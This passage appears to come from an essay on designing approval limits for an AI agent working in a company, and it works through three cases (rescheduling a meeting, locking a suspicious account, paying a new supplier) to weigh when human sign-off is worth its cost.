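Suppose an agent plans to move Wednesday's stock meeting from ten o'clock to two. Approval adds almost nothing here, because the agent can check everybody's calendar, anyone can move the meeting back, and an error will only annoy a few colleagues. The limits still need some thought, because moving the meeting back is useless by Wednesday evening, and if a customer is invited, the change also sends a message outside the company. The agent could move internal meetings without approval if it gives a day's notice, and ask about the rest.

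Suppose that at three in the morning someone logs in to the clerk's account from a country where she has never worked and starts downloading supplier records. If the agent waits for an analyst to wake up, the download may finish. If it locks the account by mistake, the clerk can't work until someone unlocks it. A standing authorisation to lock one account for an hour while alerting the analyst seems clearly better here than requiring approval for every action.

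The limits matter because an attacker might trigger lockouts to keep staff out of their systems. The company could cap the number of accounts the agent may lock and exclude accounts the company needs for recovery. Ghanem would likewise let the agent disconnect a live server within limits, but only if the company has tested automatic restoration. Locking all 500 accounts, unlike locking one, should need a person's approval even though each lock is reversible.

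The third case is a €4,800 invoice from a supplier that the company has never paid. The money may be impossible to recover, the account number came by email, and the payment can usually wait a day. New suppliers are rare enough that checking them won't exhaust the clerk. Most of the reasons for removing approval are therefore weak here. The remaining one is that the agent could earn the right to pay alone.

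Greater autonomy could in principle remove human approval, but the evidence would take a long time to collect. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and costs €7, the clerk catches 80% of bad payments, and a bad payment loses the full €4,800. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.18% of first payments are bad. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, the company would need about 1,650 first payments without a mistake. With three new suppliers a week, that would take more than ten years, and the company would probably have changed the model many times by then.

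A permanent rule is therefore reasonable for this payment, but "first payment" needs a careful definition. A fraudster could send a €20 invoice, wait for the clerk to approve it, and then send one for €4,800, or could pose as an established supplier with a new bank account. The rule should cover the first payment to any new account and the first large payment to a supplier whose earlier invoices were small.
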